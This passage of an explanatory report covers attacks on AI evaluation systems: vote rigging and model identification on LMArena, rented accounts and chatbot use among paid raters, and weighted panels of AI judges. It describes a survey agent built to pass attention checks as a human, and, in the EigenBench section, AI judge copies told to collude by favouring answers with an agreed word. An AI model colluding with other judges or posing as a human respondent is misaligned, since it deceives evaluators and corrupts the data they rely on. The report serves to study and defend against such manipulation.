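Openness also lets outsiders find faults. Truong and colleagues had to study X because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithms. Meta's system uses the same kind of formula, so it may have the same weaknesses, but outsiders cannot test for them. It is still sensible to keep an attack secret until a defense is in place. X had its new check running before Selvam and colleagues published the attack.

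X has another reason to keep its data public now that its own AI writes about half of the notes it shows. The company also runs the program that scores the notes, and public data lets other people check whether X treats its own notes like everyone else's.

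## LMArena: public votes that rank AI models

A visitor to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) types any question, and the site sends it to two models chosen at random. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. Usually only one person ever judges a given pair of answers, whereas many people rate the same note on Community Notes.

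A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each model a score $s$, choosing the scores that make this formula fit all the votes as closely as possible:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 50 points should beat it 57% of the time, rising to 64% with a 100-point lead.

### Who gains from a higher rank

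*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings influence which models people use, how companies advertise and who gets funding. A developer therefore has a motive to push its own model up or a rival's down.

Gamblers also have a reason to manipulate the ranking. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025* describes a betting market with $6 million in trading that paid out according to the top score on LMArena's leaderboard at noon on 31 December. Similar bets for November 2026 drew about $1.95 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*. A gambler needs the ranking to be wrong only when the bet is settled, so removing false votes a week later would be too late.

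Arena also sells evaluations to developers and other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Customers pay because they trust the votes, so Arena has a good financial reason to protect the votes, but some of those customers are the companies it ranks.

### Tracing an anonymous answer

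LMArena hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (January 2025) that this protection was weak. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, though the site already discarded votes when an answer named the model.

Attackers can also identify a model by its style. Because they choose the question, they can put it to many models beforehand and compare the answers. Huang and colleagues collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise each model by the words it used. With well-chosen questions, the program was right more than 95% of the time on an even mix of answers from the target model and from others. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy. Image generators leave recognisable traces too,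 according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025).

Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with 1.67 million real votes. The attacker voted only after recognising the target model:

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
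| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The third-placed model was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes, compared with 14,514 for the leader. The attacker had to ask far more questions than it needed votes, because each of the 129 models appeared in only about one contest in 65.

The vote counts in the table are probably too low, because they seem to leave out votes cast by mistake. The simulation assumed that the program wrongly recognised the target 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asked 35,000 questions would meet the target about 540 times, but would also vote in at least 1,700 contests that did not include it. These mistaken votes would be scattered across many models and so hardly affect the ranking, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

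Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, which pays for collecting the models' answers to 200 questions.

### Lifting a model by voting on others

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of the contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, January 2025) showed how to use the others. Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote on any pair can shift the whole ranking slightly. If the target ranks just below model B, a false vote for model C over B lowers B's score and may let the target overtake it.

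Min and colleagues started with about 1.5 million real votes and added 20,000 rigged ones. Their target models ranked 92nd of 129 on average. When the attacker knew every model's name, rigging only the contests that included the target lifted it by about four places, while rigging every contest lifted it by about ten. Rigging every contest still lifted the target by five or six places when it appeared in none of them.

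A more realistic test used 25 models and a program that guessed their names correctly about 79% of the time. An attacker who rigged every contest raised the target model about five places with access to the voting history, and about three with only the public scores. Rigging only the contests that included the target raised it about two places, even with perfect recognition.

Fleisig and colleagues found the same weakness in a set of 100,000 public votes on 55 models. With at most 10,000 rigged votes, 23 of the models could rise more than ten places, and a gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Models ranked just below a cluster of models with similar scores were the easiest to move up.

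The number of rigged votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of real votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so moving a model up two or three places there might take 100,000 rigged ones. But the code and search leaderboards have only about as many votes as the test data, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that a new model can be listed after 1,000 votes.

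### How well the defences work

Huang and colleagues, whose team included people who ran the site, estimated the price of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{tracing}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the program that recognises models.

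Logins and rate limits raise the first term, but not by much if accounts are cheap. Suppose the site allows 100 questions per account and an account costs $3, the price of a month's phone service in the Community Notes estimate. An attacker would need 350 accounts to ask the 35,000 questions required to push the leader into second place, which adds only $1,050. CAPTCHAs raise the second term, but attackers can pay a service to solve them.

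Rejecting repeated questions appears to raise the attacker's costs far more. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing to recognise answers to each new question costs $2.20, so 35,000 questions would cost $77,000. That estimate may be much too high, because Min and colleagues found that their program could identify models from answers to questions it had never seen.

Another defence is to flag people with unusual voting records. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely a person's votes would be if that person had typical preferences, and flag anyone whose votes are less likely than 99% of simulated honest records. This would also flag about 1% of honest visitors, a tolerable loss for a ranking based on millions of votes. The test catches attackers who vote randomly when their target model is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking instead.

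Min and colleagues found that their attack on every contest was also easy to detect at first. When the attacker cast ordinary votes about 20% of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The version that used only public scores was hard to detect even without these ordinary votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them can be detected. Larger alterations help catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

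The site can instead filter individual votes, which works even if the attacker has many accounts. Min and colleagues discarded any vote in which the loser's predicted chance of winning had been above a set limit. Rigging every contest still moved the target model up nine or ten places when the limit was 90%, and six or seven when it was 70%.

The stricter filter would considerably harm honest voting. If 71% of votes favor one model over another, the filter discards the other 29%, and the stronger model appears to win every contest. An underrated model could also have trouble rising in the rankings, because the site would throw out many of its wins as suspicious.

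### What Arena has adopted

By January 2025 the site had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes. Since July 2025 Arena has counted only a limited number of votes on the most common questions, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the visitor tries to identify a model, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 it began discarding all votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

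No entry up to 26 October 2026 describes giving any voter extra weight. Arena does give less weight to each vote on a pair of models that is compared often, so that common pairs don't dominate the scores. A false vote therefore counts more on a rare pair than on a common one, whoever casts it.

It is hard to tell how much cheating these measures have stopped. In January 2025 the operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed. That could mean few people cheat or that the filters miss more skilled cheaters. A bettor has claimed online to have rigged votes with a script and made thousands of dollars. The operators replied that their protections could discard such votes without the attacker noticing, but outsiders can't check whether they did. The researchers ran their attacks only in simulations.

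The best-documented distortion came from developers' private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put this benefit at about 11 points and said that it shrinks. An 11-point lead, which means winning 51.6% of contests, could still decide a close race. Arena now marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

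### Would weighting voters by their records help?

Arena's visitors ask whatever they like, and most of their questions have no known correct answer to check the votes against. Arena could mix in tests where the better answer is already known, such as a good answer paired with a garbled one, but a vote rigger would easily pass them.

Scoring people by how often they agree with others would be worse. If two models are 50 points apart, visitors prefer the stronger one 57% of the time. Two honest visitors with typical tastes will agree about that pair only 51% of the time ($0.57^2+0.43^2$), but a script that always votes for the higher-ranked model will agree with an honest visitor 57% of the time. Weighting votes by the log-odds of agreement would make the script's vote count about seven times as much as a person's. The script's owner could then have it cheat only when the target model appears,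 which is in one contest out of 65, and its agreement rate would hardly change.

Most voters' records are also too short to be useful. The 1.67 million votes that Huang and colleagues used came from 477,322 people, an average of 3.5 each. Giving more weight to voters with long records would shift influence from most honest visitors to the few people who vote constantly, including anyone running an attack. Arena currently ignores suspicious voters and treats the rest equally, which at least gives nobody a reason to build up a record just to gain influence.

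Someone can even manipulate the ranking without casting a false vote. Fleisig and colleagues moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th by adding contests in Hungarian, a language it did well in. Visitors who asked their questions in Hungarian and voted honestly would have the same effect, and their voting records would show nothing wrong. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting questions into groups, by language for example, and giving each group equal weight. But if Hungarian counted as much as English, an attacker who rigged Hungarian votes would need far fewer of them to move the ranking.

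Community Notes' requirement that opponents agree is hard for Arena to copy, because it needs several people to judge the same text. Arena could show each pair of answers to a few visitors chosen at random. Attackers could then no longer choose the question, and honest visitors would outvote most false verdicts. But the person who asked a question knows best what they wanted. Arena once let other people vote on the videos that models made for its users, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

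## Paid raters of AI outputs: quality scores, rented accounts and AI-written answers

Arena knows little about its voters, who cast only a few votes each. Companies that supply paid raters can know much more. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers who write prompts and rank answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published by the European privacy group noyb. Such a company can test its raters, follow their work for months and ask for their passports. But its raters need the money, which gives some of them reasons to cheat that Arena's visitors don't have.

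### How raters get work and keep it

Raters usually start with an entry test. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, every rater first scored and ranked 100 samples that already had reference labels from experts. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to real work. This test resembles the thresholds on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, but it measures skill at the job instead of past activity. The project attributes the high agreement among its raters to its recruitment and training, though people selected for agreeing with the same experts would tend to agree with one another anyway.

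Some projects keep checking raters after the entry test. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, the researchers calculated after every batch how often each rater agreed with the others and how long they spent on each story. They then graded by hand the work of anyone whose results were unusual, and replaced about 360 responses from raters who failed. Grading by hand gives good raters with unusual opinions some protection that an automatic cut-off would not.

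Known-answer tests work better when they look like the real task. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people recruited through the survey company Prolific each completed nine tasks, two of which were tests. Half got tests that gave them instructions to follow, and the other half got realistic comparisons with a reliable answer. The realistic tests were better at identifying accurate raters. Stack Overflow's gibberish edits similarly caught only reviewers who read nothing. Two tests are very few, though. Someone who picks between two answers at random passes both a quarter of the time, but would pass ten only about once in a thousand.

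Raters with good records get more work, much as Stack Overflow users with more points get more powers. Drawing on a report based on 35 interviews, Carrer writes in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) that Outlier's automated system assigns tasks using data on performance and behaviour. An anonymous worker quoted in Glassdoor's *Great opportunities, but don't treat it as a full-time job* (2025) describes three tiers, with no guarantee of promotion for good work, and complains that many reviewers don't know what they're doing. On the research platform Connect, "restricted" participants should expect few or no projects. CloudResearch's *Participant Quality Score* tells them to answer thoughtfully and in their own words, but the company does not share its scoring details.

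AI developers don't publish much either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Meta described testing Llama 2's labellers on its guidelines, sensitive topics and writing skills. But those tests were for people who wrote example answers, and it is unclear whether the people who compared answers also had to take them.

Leaked documents suggest that some records are much cruder than a calculated weight. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Screening also failed on a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ experts. According to Futurism, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases the spammers still got paid.

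### Being right alone

A score based on agreement can punish a rater for noticing something that the others missed.

Suppose a careful rater judges 100 pairs of AI answers. On 80 of them the better answer is obvious, and 95% of her colleagues choose it too. In each of the other 20, one answer contains a confidently stated error. She notices it, but 80% of her colleagues don't and choose that answer. If she reports what she thinks, she agrees with a colleague 80% of the time on average. If she reports what she expects the others to choose, she agrees 92% of the time. A company that drops everyone below 85% would drop her in the first case and keep her in the second. If it used Li's formula and counted agreement as being right, her weight would rise from 1.35 in the first case to 2.34 in the second.

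Honest raters disagree often enough for this to matter. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on labelling quotations, used test questions on which raters had largely agreed. But in one of its two collections of text, one or two people out of 15 had disagreed with the chosen label for each test question. At that rate, an honest rater would fail about one test question in ten. Agreement across all the questions was only low to medium.

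Agreement can also reflect similarity rather than skill. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long events last, dropped two of six AI models because they agreed too little with the rest. The two models that agreed most were both versions of Google's Gemini, and each may have scored well partly because the other was on the panel. Human raters who share tips in the same chat group could similarly raise one another's scores.

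It is hard to tell how often paid raters give the answer they expect from the majority, because a good guess about other people's opinions looks just like an honest opinion. Community Notes counts only ratings that people made before they knew the outcome. A labelling company can do the same by hiding other raters' answers, but that wouldn't stop the careful rater in the example, who could predict the majority without seeing them.

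### Renting someone else's record

Other people will pay to use a rater's account. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sell access to real and fake AI-training accounts. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two journalists went undercover in such groups to find out what the sellers offered.

Sellers usually offer login details for an account that has already passed verification. They also offer a residential proxy, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from a home in the right country. One seller asked the journalists for $70 for an Outlier account with a proxy, then for another $30. After the journalists paid both amounts, he demanded $50 more, and they never got the account. Someone else offered them an Indian account for $25.

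Accounts are also for rent. When the journalists posed as an account owner offering workers 40% of the earnings, six people from Kenya discussed the work with them. One called the offer "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

Wage gaps drive this trade because Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country. A British student started at $15 an hour, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. At that rate, a buyer would earn back $70 in less than five hours. A renter on a 40% share would get $6 an hour, and the owner would get $9 without doing any of the work. The Indian account was cheap because few people wanted one, which fits this explanation.

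When an account changes hands, the new user's judgements are weighted by the previous user's record. Suppose an account has been right 90 times out of 100, which gives it a weight of 2.11 under Li's formula. Its owner rents it to someone who is right 60% of the time. The renter joins a panel with five other raters who are also right 60% of the time and have a weight of 0.41 each. At first the renter outvotes the other five combined, so the panel is right only 60% of the time. With equal votes it would be right 68% of the time.

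New known-answer tests would correct this about as slowly as they expose a rater who starts lying.

The renter may also be good at the job. One of the Kenyans said he kept his accounts by submitting good work, since poor work gets accounts suspended. Another, who specialized in mathematical problems, had been using an Italian account and may well have known more mathematics than its owner. In that case he would pass known-answer tests, but a customer who wanted an Italian's opinion would not get one.

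The trade also makes whitewashing easy, since a suspended rater can buy another account for a few hours' pay. And it lets one person control many accounts. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Forty accounts in a pool of 1,000 have little power if the company assigns work at random. With five raters per item, they would form a majority on about six items in 10,000. X's random requests for ratings protect Community Notes in the same way. But Outlier releases tasks in batches, and Carrer explains that workers have to click to claim a task before somebody else does. If whoever controls the 40 accounts watched the queue closely enough to do 30% of the work, the accounts would form a majority on about 16% of items.

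### Checking who does the work

The AI-training companies forbid reselling accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider contacted it. As with the fake-review groups Amazon pursued, new groups can easily replace the old ones. Scale AI has also barred users in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. This shuts out honest people there and gives them another reason to rent a foreign account.

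Identity checks are a better remedy in principle, because they come close to Friedman and Resnick's proposal of one irreplaceable pseudonym per person. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Outlier's workers must submit identity documents and a video of their face, and that the company repeats the checks. Repeated checks should catch someone who has bought a stranger's account, but they are weaker against rental, because the owner can appear in the video whenever the company asks.

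They thought that few people would lend their identities, but some evidently will for half of another person's wages. Drivers for Uber and DoorDash have to pass a background check, but Fortune (2025) describes a thriving black market in their accounts too.

Monitoring raters as they work could reveal that a different person is typing. In complaints filed against Scale AI in October 2026, noyb alleged that Outlier records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, which noyb considers illegal in Europe. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

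The manager's 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier's checks catch some of this trade, though he could not work out how they do it. An American student who works for Outlier also noticed many more bans. But when AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves, Outlier did not answer directly. Outsiders can't tell how well the checks work without knowing how many rented accounts remain.

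### Answers from a chatbot

Even when the right person is using the account, the judgement may come from an AI. Cox (2026) found in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that employers had dismissed several contractors for using AI while working on OpenAI's models. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a count.

Other contractors review the work and look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast answers. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors, which are considered unreliable, or to tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide the signs. Stack Overflow keeps its limits on voting secret for the same reason, and in both cases the secrecy makes it harder for innocent people to defend themselves. These checks rely largely on written comments, so they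 are less useful when a rater only clicks on the better of two answers.

The pay rules can encourage shortcuts. According to a report Carrer describes, Outlier's workers told researchers that tasks usually had a limit of about twenty minutes and that anyone who took longer got half pay.

Survey research gives some idea of how common such shortcuts are. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific's participants admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. If the same share of raters relied on one chatbot and five people rated each item, chatbot users would be the majority on about 22% of items. On those items, scoring raters by agreement would raise the chatbot users' scores and lower the scores of people who had done the work themselves.

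An AI agent can also complete a whole survey alone. Westwood built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. The agent gives itself an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse like a person and types with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Given an instruction for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17.

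Prolific then tested ways of catching such agents. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a survey that five agents completed 25 times each, alongside a similar number of people:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
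| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |

Ordinary attention checks, which are simple tests with known answers, are nearly useless for detecting AI agents. If 100 of 10,000 respondents were agents, the checks would catch 32 of them and wrongly flag about 1,400 people.

Prolific's check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a financial interest in this result. It also funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't let them test the check.

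The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 25 runs of one agent will tend to fail in the same way. The test therefore shows that the check can catch five particular agents. Only one of them was designed to escape detection, and Prolific built it. Somebody who wanted to defeat the check would keep changing an agent until it passed.

Agents' abilities don't show how often they turn up in surveys. Gordon and his colleagues applied the check to about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. They also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, while the chatbots they tested did better than people on nearly all measures, so Gordon suspects the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts.

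These figures suggest that false alarms are rare, but they can't show how many agents the check misses. The study used participants with high approval ratings, so its results are weaker evidence about everyone else. It also covered surveys, and rating AI outputs can provide steadier work than a survey does, which may make it more worthwhile to build a good agent.

Known-answer tests are unlikely to reveal that a rater is using AI, because an AI may answer them better than a person would and could earn the rater an excellent record. A customer who only wanted accurate answers might not mind, but could have asked an AI directly for much less money. If the customer wanted to know what people prefer, the training data would record the AI's choices as a human's.

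### Can raters suffer retaliation?

eBay's sellers could punish a buyer because each side rated the other. Paid raters can't usually rate their customers, but other people's ratings determine whether they get more work. An AI developer has little reason to punish a rater for criticising a model's answer, since it is paying to find out which answers are bad.

The risk is greater where people judge a customer's own work. UserTesting pays contributors to record themselves trying its customers' products. The customers rate how helpful each recording was, and contributors with high ratings get more invitations. Someone who finds a product confusing therefore depends on its makers' rating for future work. eBay's history suggests that contributors could hold back criticism for fear of a bad rating, even if customers would welcome it.

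A rater may also hesitate to challenge a senior reviewer who will mark their next task. Appen lets contributors contest test questions, which resembles eBay's removal of unfair ratings. Rainforest QA, which pays people to test software, lets them dispute a rejection only once, within seven days of the review, and the company's decision is final.

Some raters get no explanation. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended his account for an unspecified breach of policy after he had earned $20 to $30, did not pay him, and never gave him a proper answer. Nothing indicates retaliation, but a rater in that position could not rule it out. Sending disputed work to a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict would help. On RentACoder, hiding ratings similarly weakened the link between the two sides' verdicts.

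## Panels of AI judges weighted by reliability

Asking an AI directly costs far less than paying a person who secretly uses one. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to check product data at Amazon, and the 267,246 judgements cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price an operator can have a whole panel of models judge every item. The models differ in skill, so the operator will want to know which ones to give more weight.

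### Reliability inferred from the comparisons alone

The Bradley–Terry formula behind LMArena's ranking assumes that every voter is equally good at telling two answers apart. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, and Xu and colleagues both drop that assumption. They give each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

$$P(\text{judge }k\text{ prefers }A\text{ to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_A-s_B)}}$$

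Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the quality scores of the two things the judge compares. Qian and colleagues call their version BT-sigma, because they use $\sigma_k=1/\gamma_k$.

In one of Xu and colleagues' panels, the judges' sensitivity ($\gamma$) ranged from 0.046 to 3.51. If two options' scores are 0.5 apart, the most sensitive judge prefers the higher-scoring one 85% of the time and the least sensitive judge 51%.

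The sensitivity $\gamma_k$ also acts as a reputation weight, because each of judge $k$'s verdicts affects the fitted scores in proportion to it. The log-odds that the judge is right about a pair are $\gamma_k$ times the gap between the two scores, so $\gamma_k$ is the log-odds weight for a gap of one.

The computer estimates the scores and the sensitivities together, without an answer key. A judge whose preferences fit the shared ranking gets a high sensitivity. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gets a lower one, because no ranking can fit all three preferences.

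Qian and colleagues tested eight small models as judges on 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. Averaging the judges' preferences gave a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking raised this to 0.494, and adding the sensitivities raised it to 0.505. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a ranking. The best single judge reached 0.504 with an ordinary ranking.

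Xu and colleagues report a larger benefit. Ten AI judges ranked 20 chatbots, and weighting the judges differently raised the correlation with the ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also correctly moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though the weighted scores of the top three differed by much less than their margins of error. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from applying the same weighted method to the full data, which gave the method an advantage.

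These methods reward consistency more directly than correctness. In the test on news summaries, a judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with its freedom from circular preferences, but only at 0.72 with its agreement with people. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, whether or not the longer answer is better. Qian and colleagues concede that their method can't detect such a preference if most of the panel shares it.

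### Reliability predicted for each item

Giving each judge a single weight also ignores that its reliability can vary between tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best of ten judges at deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at deciding whether it was complete.

Their system, Jury-on-Demand, learns from items that human experts have already scored. For each judge and type of task, it trains a program to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the expert's. The program looks at features of the text such as its length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliabilities $r_i$ and averages their scores with the weights

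$$w_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Suppose the method picks three judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the first gives an answer 1 point and the others give it 3, the weighted score is 2.1, compared with 2.33 for a plain average. Like Appen's trust scores, these weights favor the strongest judge only slightly, since the two weaker judges together still outweigh it. Leaving out the least reliable judges probably accounts for much of the method's benefit.

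In one task, the judges decided whether documents retrieved by a search supported an answer. Li and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the answers matched the experts', with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. A plain average of all ten judges scored 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, and a panel with fixed weights learned from the same kind of expert scores 0.65. Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges afresh for each item, scored 0.68, a modest gain of 0.03 over the fixed weights.

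The system needs expert scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. An operator who moves from news summaries to legal documents would have to pay experts again to be sure of the weights.

### Trust passed between models

Even experts may not agree on the right answer for traits such as kindness. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge one another. Each model answers a set of questions, and the others compare its answers with those of its rivals. *EigenBench* then combines the verdicts using EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for choosing which unfamiliar computers to download from on file-sharing networks.

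Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of its trust that judge $i$ gives to judge $j$, so that each judge's shares add up to 1. A judge's score $t_j$ is then the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

The definition looks circular, but a computer can solve it by starting with equal scores and applying the formula until they stop changing. Suppose three judges divide their trust like this:

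| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Judge C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

Each judge starts with a score of 1/3. After one round, A has (0.7 + 0.6)/3, or 0.43, while B has 0.33 and C has 0.23. After the next round, the scores are 0.37, 0.35 and 0.27, because A's higher score gives more weight to its trust in B and C. The scores settle at 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26.

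Now suppose B and C each give the other 90% of their trust and A only 10%. A's score falls to 0.09, while B gets 0.46 and C gets 0.45. If B and C gave each other all their trust, A's score would fall to zero, because none of the trust A gives them would come back.

Equal weights would not have saved A either, since two of three judges are a majority. But EigenTrust also increases the power of a minority. Suppose two judges in a panel of ten give each other 90% of their trust, and the eight honest judges give the pair 20% of theirs. The pair would receive 34% of all trust with equal weights and 67% with EigenTrust.

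Chang and colleagues describe a version that could limit this, in which human judges supply a fixed share of the trust. If they supplied half and gave the pair 20%, the pair's total would fall from 67% to 31%. This resembles the trusted starting account in the max-flow method, and it also depends on choosing the right people.

The judges in EigenBench don't know who wrote an answer, so allies need a way to recognise each other. Chang and colleagues simulated an alliance by telling some copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer any answer that contained it. They added up to five of these copies to a panel of three honest judges. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, while the honest judges' scores hardly changed relative to one another. The copies did not always follow the instruction, and the researchers expect that copies that followed it more reliably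 would dominate the ranking once they were a majority. A real alliance might not need an agreed word, since attackers on LMArena could recognise most models by their style.

EigenBench also assumes that well-behaved models are good judges of others' behaviour. This is plausible for kindness but, as Chang and colleagues admit, less so for plain speaking. They checked the method on 448 graduate-level science questions with an answer key that the judges never saw. The method correctly ordered 93 of the 105 possible pairs among 15 models. But the weights were nearly equal. The most accurate model answered 84% of the questions correctly and the least accurate 31%, yet the first had only about one and a half times the second's weight.

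### How many votes a panel is worth

All these methods work best if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven developers. 100 people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

Suppose that each judge's error has variance $v$ and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ judges then has an error variance of $v\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$, while the average of $m$ independent judges has $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

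$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Five such judges count as 1.95 votes, and a hundred count as 2.52. Adding more judges can never raise the total above $1/r$, which is 2.56.

Kohli then compared several ways of combining the verdicts. MNLI and SNLI contain the questions about pairs of sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more plausible of two explanations, and the task in RewardBench is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

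| Correct answers | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. Kohli picked the best member after seeing the results, which an operator without an answer key could not do. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 MNLI questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

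Some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable opinions, since the 100 people often disagreed. But on questions where at least 80 of them agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things slightly worse, because their errors became more alike.

Scarinci and colleagues had a larger panel of 21 judges, made up of seven models with three different prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel matched the final labels on 95.0% of products and, unlike in Kohli's study, no single judge did better.

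That comparison favoured the panel, because the researchers accepted the label another program had given a product as correct whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of products, and any single judge that disagreed with the majority on one of them was counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, so most were probably right, but some of the panel's advantage over its members may come from this rule.

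### Why new weights don't restore independence

If the judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, each judge's error consists of a part that all of them share and a part of its own. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the variance of the panel's error is

$$v\left[r+(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\right]$$

The weights affect only the second term. The shared part doesn't change, because it is the same for every judge and the weights add up to 1. In this case, equal weights make the second term as small as possible, so any other weights give a worse result.

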